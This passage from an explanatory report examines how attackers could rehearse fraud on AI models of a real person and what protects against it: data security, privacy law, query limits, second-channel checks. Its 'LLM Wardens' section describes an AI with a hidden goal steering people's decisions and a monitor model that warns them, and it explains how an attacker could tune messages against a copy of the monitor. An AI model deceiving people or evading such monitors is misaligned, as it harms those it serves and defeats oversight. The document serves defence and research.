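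Volkova and her colleagues have trained versions of their system on public data from the Philippines, China and Taiwan for the US military's Indo-Pacific Command. Planners can use them to test responses to diplomatic signals, military posturing and economic pressure before acting. The simulated people represent kinds of people, and she describes no model of a named official or voter, so in the terms used for Helen's thief, the system is an elaborate crowd model.

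Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model how a community talks without teaching it what the community values. A method called MAPLE is meant to address this, and is based on the idea that a community tends to accept the kinds of statement it already makes often. It represents existing posts as points in a mathematical space, where similar posts lie close together. It then trains the model to prefer responses from crowded regions over those from sparse ones, without human ratings.

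Volkova tested the method on posts about Russia and Ukraine from Telegram, X and the Russian network VK. After MAPLE training, the simulated responses were significantly closer to real posts than after fine-tuning alone. However, the training itself pushed the model towards regions crowded with real posts, so this result mainly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't show whether a message that changes the simulated population's opinion would also change the real population's. In the studies of simulated belief change, models gave plausible responses but still shifted position at the wrong moments, and that could easily happen here too.

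She also reports that messages refined this way reduced false belief and increased constructive sharing. Those effects seem to have occurred within the simulation, so a planner would need a trial on real people to know whether they transfer.

Businesses use the same procedure to test advertisements, web pages and products. The online-shop study described earlier is one example, and the funding of Simile, the start-up based on Park's work, suggests that investors expect many customers for simulated people. Campaigns can also test slogans on simulated voters. These buyers usually want to know what a market or an electorate will do, so a model of one named person would be little use to them.

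Selling to a business is different, because a single purchasing manager may decide on a large contract. To rehearse a pitch on that manager, a salesperson would technically only need to replace the description of a typical manager with facts about the real one. Whether a commercial service permits this depends on what it lets customers upload and whether it checks for real names. Some simulated panels model real people who gave interviews or answered surveys. Whoever runs such a panel already holds personal user models, and could rehearse on a known individual if they also had a list linking the models to the people they represent.

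Knostic's researchers simulated one person. They built a profile and a "digital twin" of him from social-media data, then created a second character to befriend him and generated conversations between the two. In the published example, the simulated target welcomes the stranger at once and soon suggests a call. The researchers did not measure any effect on a real person, and language models playing customers are known to be too agreeable. The exercise shows that the steps are easy to carry out, but neither it nor the model of Chief Justice Roberts shown at Black Hat provides evidence that simulating a target helps an attacker.

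### Why rehearsal would leave few traces

If Helen's thief succeeds, the police will have only the e-mail he sent her, because the rejected versions and the simulated replies exist only on his computer. A fraudster who knew the business well, or who asked a chatbot for a single good draft, could have sent the same message.

Success rates are unlikely to reveal that an attacker rehearsed on a model of the victim. Even a controlled trial would need a huge sample to detect the small advantage rehearsal gives, and investigators of real fraud have no control group. Many victims also never report what happened.

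An investigator who seized the thief's computer might find the model of Helen, but that wouldn't prove the thief had rehearsed on it, because he could have used it to imitate her or to draft messages in her style. A file of candidate messages with simulated replies and scores would be more convincing, if the top-scoring message matched the one Helen received. Even that would prove only that he had rehearsed, not that rehearsing made the difference, since Helen might have paid after any of the other thirty-nine messages.

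The logs of an AI provider could contain the same evidence, unless the attacker ran the model on his own machine. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) reports that OpenAI caught Chinese-speaking users using ChatGPT to produce slogans and cartoons against American trade policy. The users later posted the material on X, so OpenAI could connect the requests with the campaign. OpenAI concluded that the efforts had little or no effect.

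Rehearsal would be harder for a provider to recognise, because most of the output is never published and many legitimate users also ask a model to play a person and react to a message. These users include survey researchers, novelists and people preparing for a difficult conversation.

Insiders can expose uses that can't be found through logs or victims' accounts, though a thief who works alone has no colleagues to expose him. A disgruntled employee apparently leaked the GoLaxy files, according to the New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A company or an intelligence service needs engineers, managers and budgets to rehearse on many people, and any of these may be the source of a leak.

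There may also be few people looking for such attacks. Defense One reports that the Trump administration has largely dismantled the offices that tracked foreign influence operations. A spokesperson for the director of national intelligence disputed that this had weakened the country, saying in September 2025 that its ability to counter such operations "has never been stronger", according to The Spokesman-Review. Even before the cuts, intelligence officials did not assess whether foreign campaigns worked, because that would have meant combing through Americans' own posts.

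The more likely a case would be to become public, the more reassuring the lack of known cases is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers rehearse on models of real people. If there were only a 5% chance that such rehearsal would have become public by now, the lack of known cases should lower that estimate to about 49%. If there were an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The 5% figure seems more realistic for a lone fraudster using his own computer. The lack of known cases can't raise the estimate, however easy rehearsal would be to hide.

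The GoLaxy files are somewhat better evidence that at least one company was not rehearsing manipulation on models of individuals. They cover sales targets, staffing and the daily upkeep of fake accounts, so a working system for such rehearsal would probably appear in them. But most of the dated files are from 2023 or earlier, and the language models now available to such a company are far better at imitating a person.

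## Keeping personal data and models from attackers

Investigators would probably find little evidence after a rehearsed attack, so most defences have to work earlier, by denying the attacker something he needs. He might build a model from the person's raw history, copy a finished model or adapter, or query a model that someone else runs. Blocking one of these routes often leaves the others open. For example, Helen's firm could perfectly protect an AI model of her and still lose six years of her mail in a breach.

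### How conversations leak

People often tell chatbots what worries them and ask for advice on decisions, so their chats are useful for building a personal user model. Companies have exposed such chats several times. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. A year later a researcher named Harry gained access to 300 million messages from over 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to other companies' models. 404 Media's *massive ai chat app leaked millions of users private conversations* traces this to a misconfigured storage service, which let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user. Some people had reportedly discussed illegal activities or asked for help with suicide, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes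 300 million messages* (2026).

The app kept each user's complete chat history together, with timestamps, so a thief would not have had to work out which messages belonged to whom. But 300 million messages from 25 million people averages about 12 each, too few to model most of them. Heavy users face the most danger because they may have told the app about years of decisions.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, another third-party AI service, had left 17.6 million files open in cloud storage. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that they included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though nobody has confirmed that anyone malicious accessed the files. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the leak exposed business documents. A thief interested in Helen might learn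 more from the business documents than from her chats.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone has stolen prompts from an AI company. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how HD Moore, a researcher working with the security firm Dragos, found a way to detect some of these thefts. From July to November 2026, his team sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a different fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account. They sent each secret to only one provider and controlled the systems it led to, so if anyone tried a secret, Moore knew which provider it had leaked from.

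Attackers used secret keys from test prompts sent to three AI providers, in some cases even though the prompts carried an instruction to retain no data. OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many providers, then removed three providers, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Three is a minimum, because the test detects theft only when someone tries the keys. It would not detect someone who took a person's chats to build a model of that person.

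### Messages that belong to two people

Collecting a private archive used to take some effort. Wellyanto and colleagues had to request data from each platform separately and write their own scripts to combine it. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and send a Mac user's Apple Messages. The user has to install it and grant several permissions, including full disk access.

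*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune the plugin runs locally by default, builds no index of the messages, and reads them only when a request calls for it. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, message content stays on the user's computer unless the user chooses to save a conversation to the cloud. If so, a breach at OpenAI would not automatically expose everyone's messages. An attacker who took over the user's Mac would find the messages there with or without the plugin.

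The main objection concerns the people who text with the user. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that his contacts "will never know that I have a third party inside that application," and compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the mobile security firm Lookout thought "spyware" was a little too strong, because the user has to switch the feature on, but he agreed that it adds significant risk. People could already forward a text or paste it into a chatbot, but the plugin makes years of texts searchable at once.

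The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used contained messages from 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to this use. They removed names, used the messages for retrieval but not for training, and planned to destroy them after the study. They argue that messaging platforms should handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for one conversation and withdraw access later. But the plugin reads a local copy, so the platform can't enforce these controls. There is also no practical way to get consent from everyone who wrote to someone ten years ago.

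A supplier's archive therefore contains the messages Helen sent it. A thief who stole them would get only a small part of her mail, but the part most useful for writing a false invoice. She can't protect these messages by securing her own account.

### Encrypting and deleting the history

End-to-end encryption prevents the network and the messaging company from reading a message in transit, but the devices at both ends have to decrypt it. Encrypting a server's disks protects the data if someone steals the disks, but it would not have helped much at Chat & Ask AI, where the server sent files to anyone it treated as a user.

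Keeping data for less time reduces how much a single breach can reveal. If Helen's firm had kept mail for 90 days instead of six years, the thief would have gotten about 4% of what he downloaded. A model built from so little would probably be worse, though perhaps good enough if those 90 days included several unusual payments. Retention limits don't remove copies that already exist elsewhere, and the prompts in Moore's test show that an intruder can read data as it arrives even when the provider has promised to keep nothing.

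Deletion also has to cover whatever a company has derived from the data. Many assistants keep memories, which are short notes about a user for use in later conversations. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete these notes, and an attacker may be able to model the user from the notes alone.

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Narriva, a system that uses a person's earlier answers about privacy to write a short description of how that person makes privacy decisions. Narriva then uses the description to predict answers it already has, and revises the text until the predictions are consistently right. The finished description can be up to twenty times shorter than the original answers and predict new answers just as well as they do.

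Fawaz and colleagues count the removal of exact past interactions as a privacy gain. It protects against a blackmailer, who wants the embarrassing details, but doesn't hinder an attacker who wants to rehearse, because the persona predicts as well as the history did. If Helen's firm deleted all her old mail but kept a page about how she handles payments, the thief could rehearse just as well with that page.

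### Training on the phone

A phone can now train a per-user adapter, so the user's history never has to reach a server. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro, using people's past product reviews to predict how many stars they would give next. Training on a history of 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, and a history of 987 emptied the battery before training finished. On a second task with shorter histories, adapters trained on the phone improved predictions as much as those trained on a server.

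The phone took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules for each token of training text. At that rate, a single pass over six million tokens of Helen's mail would take almost 17 hours and more than four full battery charges. It would also tie up the phone, because the app had to stay open with the screen on. Someone could still do it over a few nights with a charger.

On-device training protects Helen from a breach at the AI provider. It doesn't protect her from malware on the phone or a thief who gets into it. It also leaves the mail on her employer's server, where the thief in this case found it. The training method also needs a base model that has already learned the task from many other people's data, and that earlier training usually happens on a server.

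As a compromise, some systems keep the history on the phone and send only the gradients, the changes that training would make to the model. Geyko and colleagues note that others can reconstruct the underlying data from the gradients.

The same result is useful to attackers. If a phone can train an adapter on someone's history, a thief with a stolen archive does not need a data centre or an AI company's permission to train one.

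### Stealing the finished model

A stolen adapter may be more useful to an attacker than a leaked file. The attacker doesn't have to build a model, and the provider may have trained the adapter on data the attacker could never collect, such as years of the user's corrections to the assistant's drafts. Adapters are also small, and each of the private ones that Sui and colleagues tested would take up about 8 megabytes at two bytes per number. Security software that checks outgoing files for names or account numbers would find none in an adapter.

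On the other hand, an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. If that model is public, as the one on the iPhone was, the thief can download it. If a company keeps it secret, he has to steal it too, and it is a far larger and usually better guarded file. An adapter is also a poor source of facts. A skilled attacker would probably gain more from the raw mail, because he could learn from it which suppliers Helen pays and what their invoices look like, and could use it to build an adapter now and a better one next year.

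Some personal user models, such as Wellyanto and colleagues' prototype, have no adapter. Protecting such a model means protecting the archive, its search index and the written profile.

A company can easily remove a person's data from a model if the data sits in her own adapter, because it can delete the file and every backup. Removal is harder if her data helped to train a shared model. Retraining that model without her data reliably removes it. Unlearning aims for the same result with less computation, by adjusting the trained model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on her data. Unlearning is hard to verify, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information, and further training can sometimes bring it back.

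Even perfect unlearning would only remove what Helen's data contributed. With Sui and colleagues' shared components, a company could delete the eight numbers that describe Helen and remove all trace of her from the components, but anyone with her mail could fit the numbers again. Tan and colleagues' network turns a written profile into an adapter, so deleting the adapter achieves little while the profile exists. Unlearning also does not affect copies that a thief has already taken.

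### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Suppose a company trains a model with a procedure M that includes some randomness, so the same data can give slightly different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also contains Helen's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

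Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with Helen's data as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the company had used her data could become at most 73% sure by studying the model. If ε is 8, that limit rises to 99.97%.

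Companies usually limit what a model can reveal about any one person by capping how far each person's data can move the model's weights at each training step, then adding random noise. The noise makes the model somewhat less accurate, but with data from enough people, the model still learns the general patterns. The same kind of noise can protect gradients sent from a phone.

The guarantee depends on whether D and D′ differ by one message or by all of one person's messages. If they differ by one message, the protection for a person weakens with every message she has written. An ε of 0.1 per message becomes an ε of 100 for someone who has written a thousand.

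For a model shared by many people, differential privacy can hide Helen's influence well. It doesn't hide what finance officers have in common, because the model would learn that without her. An attacker can therefore still rehearse on a model of finance officers in general, and can still put Helen's stolen mail in the prompt.

A per-user adapter can't have the same protection, because its purpose is to encode one person. If the dataset is Helen's mail alone, removing her data leaves nothing, so an adapter trained on her mail would have to be almost indistinguishable from one trained on no data. Suppose that 10% of adapters trained on only the random noise refuse an urgent payment request. With ε at 1, at most 27% of adapters trained on her mail could refuse it, even if Helen herself always did. Raising ε would let the adapter resemble Helen more closely, but it would give up the guarantee.

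A company could still apply the weaker version, which protects single messages, to an adapter. That would make it hard to extract a bank detail that Helen mentioned once. But the thief wants to know about her habit of ringing suppliers before she changes an account, and the adapter would still learn that habit because it appears in hundreds of messages.

### Controlling who can question the model

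Some people will want a model of themselves that others can use. In *AI YOU Town*, for example, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) imagine a virtual town where digital twins make friends with strangers and work for companies. The system can build a twin from a user's conversations without asking the user to fill in a profile. Anyone allowed to talk to such a twin can also use it to rehearse manipulating the person it represents.

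Authentication, which checks who is asking, keeps strangers away from a private model but does not stop an employee with legitimate access, someone with a stolen password or an invited guest. Baldeo's son, for example, had his mother's permission to use her chatbot when he asked it how to persuade her.

Rate limits hinder rehearsal, which depends on trying many messages on the model. The limits have to be very strict, because most of the gain comes from the early trials. In the invented example, a thief limited to three trials would still get a third of the gain he would get from a hundred. A looser limit could even help him by stopping him before he over-optimised against the model.

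The thief could get around the limit by pasting forty versions into one request and asking which of them Helen would prefer, or by spreading his trials over several accounts. A model that answers routine questions for Helen's colleagues may get dozens of requests a day, so a cap on all requests would inconvenience them before it stopped him. A cap on similar requests from any account would work better, though software would have to judge which requests are similar.

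Logs that Helen can read would remove one of the main advantages of rehearsal, which is that the target doesn't learn about failed attempts. If she saw that somebody had asked her model about a changed supplier account forty times that afternoon, she would probably be expecting the real request. Bonagiri and colleagues similarly argue that Diego, the hypothetical patient, should be able to find out whether his clinic runs simulations of him, which data it uses and who sees the results. But a log helps only if someone reads it before the attacker makes contact. The log is also sensitive, because it records how the model responded to each approach.

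Bonagiri and colleagues also want each permission tied to a purpose. A clinic allowed to simulate Diego's treatment would need a new justification, a new review and his consent before using the model to assess his insurance risk. This rule could restrain an institution that has something to lose. But it is much harder to enforce by reading the questions put to the model, because a clinician and an insurer might ask the same one. The thief's best message, a dull note about a supplier's account, also looks like ordinary work.

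Filters would work better against cruder approaches. Lin and colleagues' system has a monitor that checks conversations for manipulation, including romance scams and investment fraud, and can warn the user, restrict what the system does or ask for further verification. The monitor is meant to protect users, but a similar one could check what strangers say to a twin. However, an attacker can learn from each refusal which of his drafts looks suspicious and use that to write a better one.

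A provider could also refuse to simulate named people. Separate software would have to check the requests, because users can get a model to ignore instructions in its prompt, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out about limits on digital twins in general. Even then, an attacker could replace the name with a description such as "a finance officer who writes like this." A strict rule would also hinder legitimate users.

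All of these controls work only while the attacker has to go through someone else's service. If he copies the model to his own computer, or builds a shadow twin from stolen mail with a public language model, he can run a thousand trials overnight with no login, cap or filter to stop him and no log that anyone else can see. Query controls are therefore most useful against insiders and guests, and against attackers who can query a good model but can't copy it.

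### Whether holding less data would help

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a task needs. A company can't leak data it never had, and criminals have less to use for identity theft, blackmail and ordinary fraud. These benefits hold even if personal user models never work well.

The case for protecting personal data is weaker when the threat is rehearsal. In the Columbia mega-study, a few demographic details predicted people's answers almost as accurately as their full records did. Helen's age, job and employer are easy to find, and no retention policy will remove them from the internet. Keeping her mail from the attacker can remove only the part of his gain that comes from modelling her rather than people like her. In the invented example, the best possible protection of her data would reduce his gain by one point out of five, or by almost nothing if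 his personal model were as weak as most of those tested so far.

But that comparison averages over many kinds of question, so a few relevant records may reveal much more than the average suggests. Fawaz and colleagues' predictions were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than those of a model with no personal information, and reached 87% on a set of data-sharing decisions. Their personas drew on the same people's earlier answers about privacy, and worked better when those answers described what people did as well as what they thought, though part of the gain might have come from demographics alone. In *HugAgent*, too, personal records helped far more when they covered the subject being asked about.

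If this applies to payments, a firm would do better to move Helen's emails about unusual invoices into a separate system that few people can search than to cut the volume of data it stores. It could delete nine tenths of her mail and leave the thief as well off as before if the remaining tenth contained her decisions about those invoices. The firm can't delete these emails, because auditors will ask for them and the firm may need them to recognise a payment that looks out of character.

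Minimisation also makes an assistant less useful to the person it protects. An assistant that remembers nothing about Helen can't draft a reply in her style or remind her what she agreed with a supplier last spring, and many people will accept some risk to get that kind of help.

Public figures benefit least from these protections. A senator can't delete her speeches and votes, and language models have probably been trained on many of them. Researchers built their model of Chief Justice Roberts entirely from public records. Refusing to simulate named people might help politicians more than it helps Helen, because a provider can keep a list of senators but not of finance officers. An attacker who left out the senator's name to get past the filter might also lose access to some of what the model learned about her in training. But he could still paste in her speeches, or avoid the filter by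 running a public model on his own computer.

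## What protects a person once a model of them exists

Access controls can fail, and they don't apply to a shadow twin built from public posts. In either case, the law may still forbid what the attacker does with the model, and the target may still get help when the attacker's message arrives.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Suppose that Helen works in an EU country. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act would then apply to the thief's system if it met four conditions, which the European Commission explained in guidelines in February 2025:

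1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
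4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A false invoice written by AI probably meets all four conditions once Helen has received it. The Commission's examples include scams and "personalised manipulation", in which a system tailors messages to an individual's personal data. The exemption for private users would otherwise cover Baldeo's son, but the Commission says crime never counts as a purely personal activity.

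Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but the Commission accepts that they may look at one individual's reaction if the manipulation is very personalised. This helps against rehearsal, because the message that works best on Helen might not work on most other finance officers.

The ban is much harder to apply while the thief is still rehearsing, because his techniques have so far acted only on a simulation. If he gives up, they will never distort anyone's behaviour. The ban doesn't require harm to have happened yet, and his objective is clear, so an authority could argue that he is already using a system whose objective is to deceive the person modelled. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, since they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

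The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The Commission says developers may experiment during this phase with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. A company could therefore train a sales agent on simulated customers and come under the ban only when it releases the agent. Someone who rehearses with a finished user model has a weaker claim to this exemption, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a European counterpart of the CIA's chatbot.

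The third condition, a substantial effect on behaviour, may be the hardest to prove against a campaign or an advertiser, because rehearsal may raise a message's chance of success by only one or two percentage points. An authority could rarely show that a particular person would have decided differently if the sender had chosen another version of the message.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under this ban, an authority doesn't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. But few weaknesses that a personal user model might reveal would qualify. The Commission excludes loneliness, for example, because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still fall under the first ban. Helen's trust in familiar suppliers presumably wouldn't qualify either.

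Nobody has yet tested these readings in a published case, as far as early reports show. The bans took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement and that enforcement powers were split among many authorities.

### Data protection law applies earlier

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as someone collects or uses personal data, including public posts, so it covers both building the model and running each simulation. It defines profiling as automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting her reliability or behaviour. Asking a model whether Helen would approve an invoice fits that definition, even if the answer is wrong. All of this requires a lawful basis, which the thief does not have.

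The model itself may also count as personal data. The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, considered when an AI model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. It concluded that a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous, and gave the example of a model fine-tuned on one person's voice to mimic it. An adapter trained on Helen's mail to answer like her seems very similar. Other models can also hold personal data if their weights have "absorbed" it and someone could extract it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The question matters less for a user model built with prompting or retrieval, because the archive and the written profile are personal data anyway.

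Helen can request the deletion of her data if someone has used it unlawfully. An authority can order this without a request from her, and can have the whole model erased if a smaller remedy won't work and the order is proportionate. According to the EDPB, a company that takes over someone else's model should consider whether the training data came from a breach. A firm that bought a ready-made model of Helen without checking this might have to explain why.

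People can also object to profiling. If a company rehearses a sales pitch on a model of a purchasing manager, she can object to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the company must stop. But she has to know about the model first, and a thief won't tell her. A company that gets her data from someone else must generally tell her within a month, and no later than its first message to her. It could therefore rehearse for several weeks, then notify her in the same e-mail as the pitch that did best.

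The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is less useful because it covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and choosing which message to send her would rarely count as one.

EU governments are negotiating changes to the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, their Council agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data. Talks with the European Parliament come next. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would create "massive loopholes for AI". Those loopholes might help a company that builds user models openly, but would make little difference to a thief.

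### American and British law

In the United States, much of the relevant privacy law comes from the states. California's privacy act treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of someone's preferences, predispositions, behaviour and attitudes. Such a profile is close to a personal user model, and the act applies even before anyone contacts the person. But it covers only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data. It also excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from the person.

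Other state laws protect a person's name, likeness or voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for instance, covers imitations of a voice and tools made to produce them. These laws mostly concern copies that other people see or hear, so they probably don't cover a text-only model that an attacker keeps private.

Criminal law fits the thief better. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud and an electronic communication across state or national borders to carry it out, and it can apply even if the victim never pays. It would normally apply once the thief writes to Helen. If he rehearses on a cloud service, a prosecutor might argue that his prompts already count as that communication.

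Britain's Fraud Act 2006 goes further by making it an offence to possess any article, including programs and data, for use in fraud. The thief could be guilty before he contacts anyone, if prosecutors can prove what he meant to do with the model. He also broke the law when he took the mail. Existing law covers his rehearsal reasonably well, but the police are unlikely to find out about it in time.

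### Regulating the model itself

Bonagiri and colleagues propose judging models of people on five axes:

- Authority is what the model may do on the person's behalf, such as booking an appointment or committing to a contract.
- Autonomy is whether it acts only on instructions or can start things itself.
- Access and control cover who may inspect, correct, suspend or retire the model, and who may see its outputs.
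- Accountability is who answers for harm, and how people can investigate it and get redress.
- Availability is who can obtain such a model's benefits, who can refuse to have one, and whether it gives its operators too much power.

A model used for rehearsal only answers its operator, so it has almost no authority or autonomy, and rules written for AI agents would treat it as fairly harmless. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that the model of Diego, the hypothetical patient, also sends no messages and spends no money, but the clinic's staff act on its predictions.

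They argue that existing law regulates data, decisions and actions, and often intervenes too late. Diego might agree to the clinic using his records without realising that staff will simulate his reactions. A campaign could test its persuasion on a shadow twin without making a formal decision about the person. The right to correct one's data is hard to use when the disputed claim is an internal state of a model, with no entry to edit. An institution can also avoid individual rights by saying it models only "patients like Diego" and then applying the results to him.

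Bonagiri and colleagues would therefore regulate a model of a person's mind before anyone acts on it. People could learn about any simulation, limit its purpose, dispute the model's description of them and, where feasible, have the model retired. A clinic would need separate consent for collecting data, modelling the patient, simulating reactions and intervening. Independent reviewers would examine high-risk uses, including any without meaningful consent.

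They would also treat a model's capacity to influence someone as a reason to regulate it, however accurate the model is. This approach suits rehearsal, because an authority would have great difficulty measuring how well a model predicts one person's reactions to pressure.

The AI Act now provides a comparable protection for images. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains. The ban applies even if the image deceives no one and changes no one's behaviour.

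However, a personal user model may be harder to recognise than an intimate image. The thief's model could be a folder of e-mails and a public language model that together simulate Helen only while he is asking questions. A broad ban would also cover an employee who asks a chatbot how his boss will take his resignation. Any workable rule would have to depend on how people use such a model, as Bonagiri and colleagues' proposal largely does.

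Such rules would not stop a thief, even if a clinic with lawyers and auditors followed them. Bonagiri and colleagues partly address this problem in their discussion of shadow twins. They want regulators to assume that others will misuse these models, because safeguards inside a product can't stop third parties from building shadow twins out of data that already exists elsewhere. The rules would apply to whoever makes and uses claims about a person's mind, whether or not that person signed up for a product.

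This reply works fairly well for the insurers, employers, platforms and campaigns they have in mind, which have something to lose. It does little against a lone thief, since classifying his model as high-risk doesn't help anyone find it. At most, the classification would make him easier to convict, because prosecutors who found the model would have to show only that he built it without Helen's consent, not that it helped to deceive her.

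### A second model that watches the conversation

If the law doesn't stop the attacker, software might still warn the target. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a language model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI system and sends the person private advice when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block or rewrite messages, so the person still decides what to do.

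In one study, 120 people recruited online each made four decisions in conversation with an AI: whom to hire, which business plan to present, which fund to invest in, and which computer files to let a coding assistant access. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some participants had a second AI model, called a warden, in all four conversations, and the rest had none. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the model with the hidden goal, Gemini 3 Flash.

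Participants chose what the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files, 38 for the business plan and 19 for the hiring task, where it could be due to chance. Some participants would presumably have made the adversary's choice without any persuasion, so 65.4% overstates the adversary's influence, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

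The warden also reduced the share of participants who made the right decision with an honest AI, by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, it often misclassified a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the choice. In the task involving files, the harm was smaller than it looks, because participants usually offered the assistant a narrower alternative, such as uploading one document, instead of simply refusing.

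Even a small loss of honest requests adds up when fraud is rare. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the trial's average rates apply, the warden would spoil about 245 honest requests for every fraud it prevented. A finance department might accept that if each spoiled request meant a short phone call and the fraud was worth £400,000, but most people would soon ignore such a warden.

For half of the manipulative conversations, the adversary had the participant's scores on five personality traits and answers to a few questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference in any task. The adversary's success rate changed by −0.2 points for the files, +3.7 for the investment, −18.8 for hiring and +20.1 for the business plan. Each comparison had only about 30 conversations per side, so chance could easily produce differences of 20 points. Wachowiak and colleagues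 acknowledge that the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. They found no effect in their much larger set of simulations either. However, the profiles contained far less information than a model built from years of mail.

The simulations, which comprised 16,212 conversations in 14 scenarios, also tested different wardens. The adversary succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with one no more capable than the target, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. A warden that explained its suspicion reduced the adversary's success by 23 points more than one that sent only a fixed warning. However, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so a good explanation might help a busy finance officer less than it helped the simulated targets.

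It is also unclear why the warden worked on people. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that its advice, its alerts or just its presence might have made participants more careful.

None of these adversaries had practised against the warden. A real attacker could add a copy of a warden to his rehearsal loop and discard every message that triggers a warning. The trial's warden was an ordinary commercial model with public instructions to look for false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt, growing pressure and attempts to get round procedures, and to stay silent if a request appeared routine and reasonable. The thief's dull note about a supplier's changed account contains none of those warning signs. He also sends only one message, whereas the trial's warden had 9 to 11 turns to notice a pattern.

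A warden would probably be more useful against a chatbot that adapts to its target during the conversation, because it can't test every reply in advance without slowing the conversation down. Helen would be safer if she ignored the message's wording and based her reaction on what it asks her to do.

### Checks that do not depend on the wording

A second-channel check confirms a request by a different route from the one it arrived by. In Helen's case, someone would ring the supplier on a number from the firm's own records to ask whether it had changed its account. The wording of the e-mail has no effect on the supplier's answer.

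Suppose an ordinary false invoice has a 10% chance of success, and rehearsing on a perfect model of Helen raises the thief's chance to 15%. Her firm then introduces a phone call to verify invoices. The call is made and exposes the fraud 95% of the time, whatever the message says. The thief's chance falls to 0.5% without rehearsal and 0.75% with it, so rehearsal now adds a quarter of a percentage point instead of five points.

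This works only if Helen can't decide to skip the call. If the call is up to her, the thief can rehearse until he finds a message that doesn't prompt one, as he did with the dull note. The firm could prevent this with payment software that holds every payment to a changed account until a colleague has recorded the call. The colleague also shouldn't take the number from the e-mail, since the thief could answer the call himself, perhaps with a cloned voice.

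Requiring a second person's approval helps because a thief then needs a message that works on two people. If each would approve it 10% of the time and they judged independently, both would approve it 1% of the time. In practice, the second person often trusts the first, so the protection is likely to be weaker.

There is little direct evidence on how well such checks work against AI persuasion. One of Wachowiak and colleagues' simulated scenarios had the target verify a passcode that only honest requesters knew, but they give no separate result for that scenario. Bonagiri and colleagues want high-stakes actions by a digital twin to require confirmation, but did not test this. Banks already make some checks of this kind. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name on a transfer with the name on the receiving account. A thief can still get past this check by opening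 an account in a similar name.

A waiting period gives tiredness, hurry and emotional pressure time to pass, and it takes away the advantage of sending a message on the evening when the target is least likely to resist. In the PersuasionTrace conversations described earlier, people who had changed their minds drifted part of the way back later. This suggests some of the effect wears off quickly, though PersuasionTrace did not test a delay before a decision.

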